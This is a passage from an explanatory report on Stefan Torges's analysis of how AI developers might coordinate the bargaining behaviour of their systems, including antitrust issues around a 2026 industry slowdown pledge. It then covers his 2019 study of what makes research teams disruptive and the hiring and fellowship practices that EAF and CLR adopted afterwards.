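| Type of cost | Compatible systems | Joint system |
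|---|---|---|
| Search (finding partners) | Very low, because there are few relevant developers and they know each other | About the same |
| Bargaining (settling the terms) | Possibly high, because technical standards are complicated | Possibly high, because a new institution is complicated |
| Governance and enforcement | Very low, because breaking the agreement hurts both sides | High, because two separate teams must learn to work together |

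The difference lies almost entirely in the last row, and it grows with the number of developers. Torges also knew of no case in which rivals had merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. They usually agreed on standards or conventions instead. He took this as weak evidence that developers would lean towards compatible systems, even though a joint system looked better for the world. He made an exception for a small group of private developers who understood the astronomical stakes and were moved by them, and he would have been surprised if transaction costs put them off.

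The low enforcement cost is the least certain part of the comparison. Torges acknowledged that a party in repeated play may break off coordination to force a better deal, that new leaders may value an old agreement differently, and that developers may abandon an agreement once carrying it out becomes burdensome. Even developers who mean to keep the agreement need some way to check that their systems are compatible, which is hard when the relevant features exist only in learned behaviour.

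### What Torges proposed

Torges offered his interventions as directions to explore, said that he did not endorse all of them without reservation, and warned that some might do unforeseen harm:

- Researchers could make developers aware of the problem, for example with benchmarks that show how AI systems fail to cooperate when their developers have not coordinated.
- Standards bodies and industry groups could host negotiations, where developers can trade concessions on one issue for gains on another.
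- Researchers could identify obvious compromises for the AI safety community to promote, and explain how the worst outcomes might happen.
- Developers could build trust by first reaching agreements on other matters.
- Laboratories could train their systems together or enter them in shared tournaments, which might make the systems compatible even if nobody understood the underlying problem.
- Regulators could require developers to test new systems against existing ones in a sealed environment. Later developers would adapt to the first system, but this could worsen a race to deploy first and set the terms.
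- Advocates could promote joint systems, perhaps only in close races, to limit the side effects.

Some of these proposals weaken the argument from ignorance, because the more developers learn about how different arrangements would play out, the better they can tell which one favours them. Ideally, researchers would explain the danger of conflict well before anyone can predict who gains from each way of preventing it.

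### Antitrust law and the race between companies

Torges mentioned antitrust law only in a footnote and a list of open questions. The issue is now disputed in the United States, but in relation to slowing AI development rather than to how AI systems bargain.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn agreements to limit output whatever their justification. A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Safety may not work as a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers used it to justify a ban on competitive bidding.

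Agreeing on compatible features wouldn't in itself limit output, so it should carry less legal risk than a pause. The risk might rise if the systems negotiate prices for customers, because common rules for dividing the gains could then look like price-fixing. A merger to build a joint system would face its own antitrust review. If a law required developers to act, as with Torges's mandatory tests, most of the antitrust problem should disappear, but developers would still have an incentive to deploy first.

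Companies have already met this obstacle. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' products sued. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, and that it cites Amodei's remark that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

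*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission called himself "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief did not expect to need one and pointed out that airlines already share safety information. Two senators have proposed a partial exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is enough.

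Others doubt that rival companies would cooperate even if the law allowed it. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Felstead notes that no laboratory paused after an open letter in 2023 asked all of them to do so for six months.

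Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts finds this too fatalistic. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) names four leaders who have warned of a huge and imminent danger from AI: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei. She asks whether such rich, powerful and capable people, if they decided together to pause, would really fail to win over everyone else they needed or to work out how to verify the pause. She asks much the same about reaching an agreement with China's leader. Her post consists mostly of questions, so she challenges the pessimists to name the obstacle more than she proves that there is none. The events of September partly support her view, since the same four men agreed in public within a day, but those events also revealed a legal obstacle that she had not mentioned.

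Neither view applies directly to Torges's problem. A company can gain by breaking a pause, but making its systems incompatible with everyone else's risks a conflict that would harm it too. Compatibility also doesn't require anyone to give up a lead or stop selling products. Pessimists could therefore be right about pauses but too gloomy about compatible systems. However, if compatibility means building systems that concede more often, each company will again be tempted to leave the conceding to its rivals.

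Torges thought competing national projects might be far more reluctant to join forces than companies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint and races to superintelligence only because it expects others to race. Good verification could then be enough to prevent the race. They reject the view that the race is inevitable and that attempts at international cooperation are naive. But the developers Torges discusses might still disagree about which arrangement to adopt, even if they trusted each other completely.

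### Coordination between developers today

Companies now have standards for communication between AI agents, but these standards don't specify which offers an agent should accept. Metacircuits' *The internet of agents will make or break democracy* notes that Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents from different makers exchange messages, has a place for information about an agent's reputation, but that this place is still empty. A record of past dealings could reduce agents' uncertainty about each other, but it would not settle a disagreement about what is fair.

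OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's models, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage. Even if it had succeeded, it might not have covered bargaining, since examining a rival's model is different from making two models negotiate. The two companies and Google also plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This is the sort of forum Torges wanted, and its members could choose to address bargaining between AI systems.

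The best-known promise to join forces is the "assist clause" in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project has compatible values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Torges saw good reason to think that OpenAI added the clause to prevent a race rather than to secure its own success.

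The clause has become less prominent. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, though they do foresee working with other projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and a 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to keep publishing it. This requirement doesn't oblige OpenAI to act on the clause. The clause also leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't cover how separate AI systems should bargain.

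Proposals for a single international project come closest to Torges's joint system. Katzke and Futerman cite one such proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium of Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). If every relevant developer took part, there would be no rival systems to bargain with each other, but the governments involved would first have to agree on what the system was for.

Paliskara and colleagues compare the two options on a small scale, with a single agent serving all users resembling a joint system and teams of agents resembling separate ones. When users shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, Claude Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Teams often failed at basic steps. As Claude Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything at all fell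 from 66% to 10%. In group orders and bookings, other agents nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent completing the purchase, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of cases.

Shared rules often closed the gap between teams and single agents. In a simulated clinic, three written instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. This is encouraging for compatible systems, and the instructions resemble the written guidelines on Torges's list. But the instructions told agents to book urgent patients promptly and act on what they heard. The agents did not have to reconcile rival standards of fairness and had not committed themselves to rejecting unfair offers. Each team also seems to have used a single model, so the experiments did not test coordination between developers. The tournaments between laboratories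 that Torges proposed would come closer to testing his argument, especially if failing to agree left the agents worse off.

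## What did Torges conclude about building research teams and hiring for them?

Torges's other main subject was how to organise research. In 2019 he tried to find out what lets some groups open up a new field or change society. He asked because s-risks were so new that EAF's research group, FRI, could give its researchers little guidance. He wrote up his answer at length and presented it at a conference in London as *Ingredients for building disruptive research teams* (2019). By "disruptive" he meant having an outsized effect on research or on society, for instance through technology or policy.

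### The evidence

Torges found very little academic work on disruptive teams, so he relied mainly on research about productive ones. Bland and Ruffin (1992) reviewed roughly 80 studies and listed twelve features of productive research groups, without calculating how much each one matters. *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) combined 104 studies with about 50,000 participants, but these covered work teams in general.

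He added seven case studies:

- the RAND Corporation, which shaped American nuclear strategy;
- the Santa Fe Institute, which pioneered the study of complex systems;
- Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which developed much of modern personal computing;
- Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor;
- Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive aircraft group;
- the Los Alamos Laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs;
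- the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

He spent about ten hours on each, mostly on one or two authoritative accounts.

Hülsheger and colleagues report corrected correlations, written ρ. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Questionnaires measure things like "vision" imprecisely, which makes the observed correlation smaller than the real one. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For example, if the observed correlation is .40 and the reliabilities are .80 and .85, then ρ = .40/√(.80 × .85) ≈ .49.

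So ρ estimates how closely two things would go together if researchers could measure both perfectly. It doesn't reveal which causes which. A clear vision may make a team innovative, or success may convince a team that its vision was clear. The correction also can't remove a bias that affects both measures. Team members nearly always rated their own team's vision or communication, and in many studies they rated its innovation too. Hülsheger and colleagues therefore also separated the results by who or what measured innovation:

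| Team feature | All studies | Self-ratings | Ratings by others | Objective measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | .493 | .527 | .392 | .179 |
| External communication | .475 | .558 | .361 | – |
| Support for innovation | .470 | .455 | .482 | .371 |
| Internal communication | .358 | .590 | .261 | – |
| Participative safety | .148 | .341 | .096 | .092 |

Torges used the figures for all studies, which put vision first. In the studies where supervisors, peers or experts did the rating, support for innovation came first and the association with vision was about a quarter weaker. Objective measures, such as counts of patents, show the same pattern but come from only two or three studies each. These results weaken the case for ranking vision first, but they strengthen his case for giving researchers money, equipment and staff support.

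### The ingredients

Torges gave priority to excellent researchers. Leaders in the case studies went to great lengths to recruit them, and Bob Taylor of PARC held that ten good people could not match a single great one. Torges was very confident that good teamwork can't make up for ability below a certain level. He doubted that this level was lower than the 80th percentile of PhD holders in a field like physics. That figure was his own judgement, and Hülsheger and colleagues did not study individual ability.

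A shared vision, such as PARC's "office of the future", lets people choose their own projects and still work in the same direction. Torges mentioned one possible counterexample, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which simply gathered brilliant people in one building.

He also favoured autonomy. In PARC's computer science laboratory, everyone reported directly to Taylor and only one weekly meeting was mandatory. The centre's leaders had demanded at least five years free from pressure to make products. Bell Labs and Los Alamos had formal hierarchies, but each employed more than 3,000 people, and Torges thought hierarchy suited engineering projects with a definite goal. Bland and Ruffin warned that too much autonomy is especially bad for new researchers. This was a concern for FRI, which had no experienced research leader.

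Leaders with research experience can give staff substantive help, earn their respect and recruit through their own contacts. Taylor was the only leader in the case studies without such experience, and several accounts suggest that this held him back. Torges admitted that he believed leaders were important largely because the idea seemed plausible, and that stories about famous groups naturally focus on their leaders.

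The evidence for psychological safety, or feeling able to disagree without losing status, is weak and indirect. The nearest measure in the meta-analysis, participative safety, also includes having a say in decisions, and its correlation with innovation may be negative in some settings. Torges also relied on the correlation between team cohesion and innovation (.307) and on descriptions of close-knit groups. But researchers at PARC shouted "bullshit" at speakers, and RAND held "murder board" meetings to pick new ideas apart. Torges suggested that this harshness might help only where people deeply respect one another. He did not know how to create psychological safety.

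Torges guessed that the best size for a research team was under 15 people, but would not have been very surprised if it were around 100. Hülsheger and colleagues found that larger teams were more innovative (.259), but that their individual members were, if anything, slightly less so (−.101). Torges gave more weight to a study by Wu, Wang and Evans of over 65 million papers, patents and software products. According to Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019), the study found that solo authors were 72% more likely to be disruptive than teams of five.

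Torges rejected a literal reading of that result, which would favour working alone, because the study counted only co-authors and left out colleagues who influence a researcher without co-authoring the paper. His figure of 15 doesn't come from any of these studies, and he called it a wild guess.

More recently, Baten (2025) found that papers with a high share of first-time authors tend to be more disruptive, especially when the beginners work with other early-career researchers or with people who have disrupted a field before. This is also only a correlation, but it is a reason not to judge excellence by publication record alone.

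The last major ingredient was a theory of change, a plan for how findings will reach people who can use them. Torges thought a good one could multiply the impact of research a hundredfold and a bad one could make it harmful. Neither academic source lists this factor, so he relied on the case studies and what he called a strong intuition. RAND wrote directly for the American military, and visiting scholars took the Santa Fe Institute's ideas home with them. His cautionary example was PARC, whose owner, Xerox, failed to exploit most of its inventions and lost out to Apple and Microsoft. But PARC was in his sample because those inventions still changed society, so a group can evidently be disruptive even if its owner has a poor plan.

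### How far the method can be trusted

Torges chose his seven cases because they had succeeded, so they can't show whether failed laboratories also had brilliant staff and inspiring visions. He acknowledged that his sample was tiny, that he had no control group, and that the factors that matter most may not make good stories. He thought the most likely flaw was vague categories, since readers can interpret a word like "vision" to fit what they already believe. He concluded only that the best disruptive teams probably combine many of these ingredients, and that a team with them may still fail because luck and timing also matter.

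One reader, who had designed research organisations for governments and companies, agreed with the general direction but warned that copying the list could easily produce a mediocre organisation. He thought leaders must pursue their own vision and be the technical equals of their staff, and that each member needs expertise nobody else on the team has. He also thought teams should have limited resources and a concrete objective, because otherwise researchers have little reason to abandon unpromising ideas.

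Another reader made a similar point about resources, citing the mathematician Richard Hamming, who thought that poor working conditions often forced people to be creative. Torges was unsure how to resolve this, since some research is impossible without the best equipment. A third reader said his father, who had spent forty years at PARC, considered great people and a great leader the most important factors. Like Torges's case studies, these comments rely on experience and anecdotes, so they can't settle the matter either.

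### The 2018 hiring round

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had worked on how to recognise excellent people the year before, when it redesigned its hiring process to fill two posts, an operations analyst and a research analyst for grantmaking. "Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round" (2018), which Torges wrote for the organisation, reports that 66 people applied within two weeks and that EAF made two offers six weeks later, after about 400 hours of staff time.

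| Stage | What candidates did | What EAF thought it added |
|---|---|---|
| Application | CV, 13 written questions and a 40-minute reasoning test | A useful first filter, though the form was too long |
| Work tests | One assignment for operations, two for research | A lot of new information |
| Interviews | Two interviews of 45 minutes | Little new information |
| Trial | A week of work, usually in Berlin, plus reference checks | Very useful, though no reference was decisive |

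To limit bias, two people scored the written answers without seeing names, one question at a time, and shuffled the candidates after each question. Once they saw the names, they could advance more candidates but not remove any. A colleague later pointed out evidence that this practice may lead employers to hire fewer women, and EAF accepted that as some reason to stop hiding names.

Among the research candidates, first-stage scores had a correlation of −.06 with work-test scores. EAF had hoped for a somewhat higher correlation, since both stages should favour people who would do the job well. But only nine research candidates had work-test scores, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.70 to .63, and the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or absent. The correlation for operations candidates was .57, but there were only seven of them and the interval runs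 from −.32 to .93, so the true correlation may be the same for both roles.

EAF had also already rejected the applicants with the lowest first-stage scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when only high scorers remain. Nobody knew how well the work test itself predicted job performance.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was convinced that both chosen candidates were excellent fits. But in its review of 2019, it wrote that one had declined an offer and the other had not worked out in the first few months. The research post stayed empty, which was partly why EAF's grant fund still held $600,000. EAF concluded that it should perhaps have hired even more slowly and made sure it understood the roles better. The failed hire is the only published result from the job itself, and it doesn't support EAF's confidence, though one such case isn't enough to discredit the hiring process.

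EAF was also considering an eight-week application period and a trial of up to four weeks. One reader calculated that hiring would then take at least 17 weeks, and objected that few people with jobs could take a month off for a 50% chance of an offer.

### What FRI and CLR did next

Much of Torges's advice to FRI confirmed what it was already doing. He wanted it to keep a high bar for researchers, involve all of them in hiring, give them freedom and support, and continue to hold workshops with other organisations. Three of his points required more change:

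- FRI had people who excelled at leadership and people who excelled at research, but nobody who did both. He thought existing staff should gain the missing experience, because such a person would be hard to hire.
- Remote work seemed costlier than he had assumed, so FRI should try to create an office that researchers would be willing to move to.
- FRI should invest more in psychological safety, perhaps by asking its researchers what they needed or trying different kinds of retreat.

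The study did figure in the planning of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In the same review, EAF named research leadership and physical proximity as its main lessons. EAF hoped Clifton would become lead researcher in mid-2020, and it expected some remote staff to join its new London office. EAF's reasons for moving to London fit Torges's advice but don't show that his study led to the decision. By early 2022 CLR had three research leads, including Clifton, although one of the other two worked alone and the other had only an assistant.

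The Effective Altruism Foundation held three workshops in 2019, but they can't be credited to the study because the foundation had already planned one in its strategy for that year. The one near San Francisco drew 21 researchers from groups including DeepMind and OpenAI, who rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. The pandemic prevented any workshops in 2020.

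Whether any of this improved the research is unknown. At the end of 2021, CLR still had no systematic way of evaluating it.

Recruitment was the clearest success. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran its first summer research fellowship, a three-month programme. CLR reported that 67 people applied and all 11 who received offers accepted, though two postponed until 2021. It credited the programme with at least four hires and two grants. Seven of the nine fellows who took part that year answered a survey, and all considered the fellowship at least three times as valuable as their alternative. But several of them had a job, a grant or a trial with CLR at the time.

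The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also started online introductory seminars because one-to-one calls were a slow way to teach newcomers its ideas. It named Torges as a contact for the first seminar, which was for people who had not yet talked much with its staff. About fifteen people attended each of the two seminars in early 2021. CLR later created a foundations course and more seminars, and *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars* recommends both to people interested in the fellowship.

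The fellowship gives CLR far more time to judge a person's work than the one-week trial of 2018 did. EAF had already wanted a longer trial, though the hiring round may not have inspired the fellowship. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship* page, the programme has run every year since 2020 and most researchers hired in the last four years were former fellows. Stastny began the paper on normative disagreement as a fellow, and Daniel Tan developed the work that became inoculation prompting. Cook, who later helped lead CLR, was a fellow in 2021. Some of these people might have joined CLR anyway, since the fellowship attracts and selects people who already want to do this kind of research.
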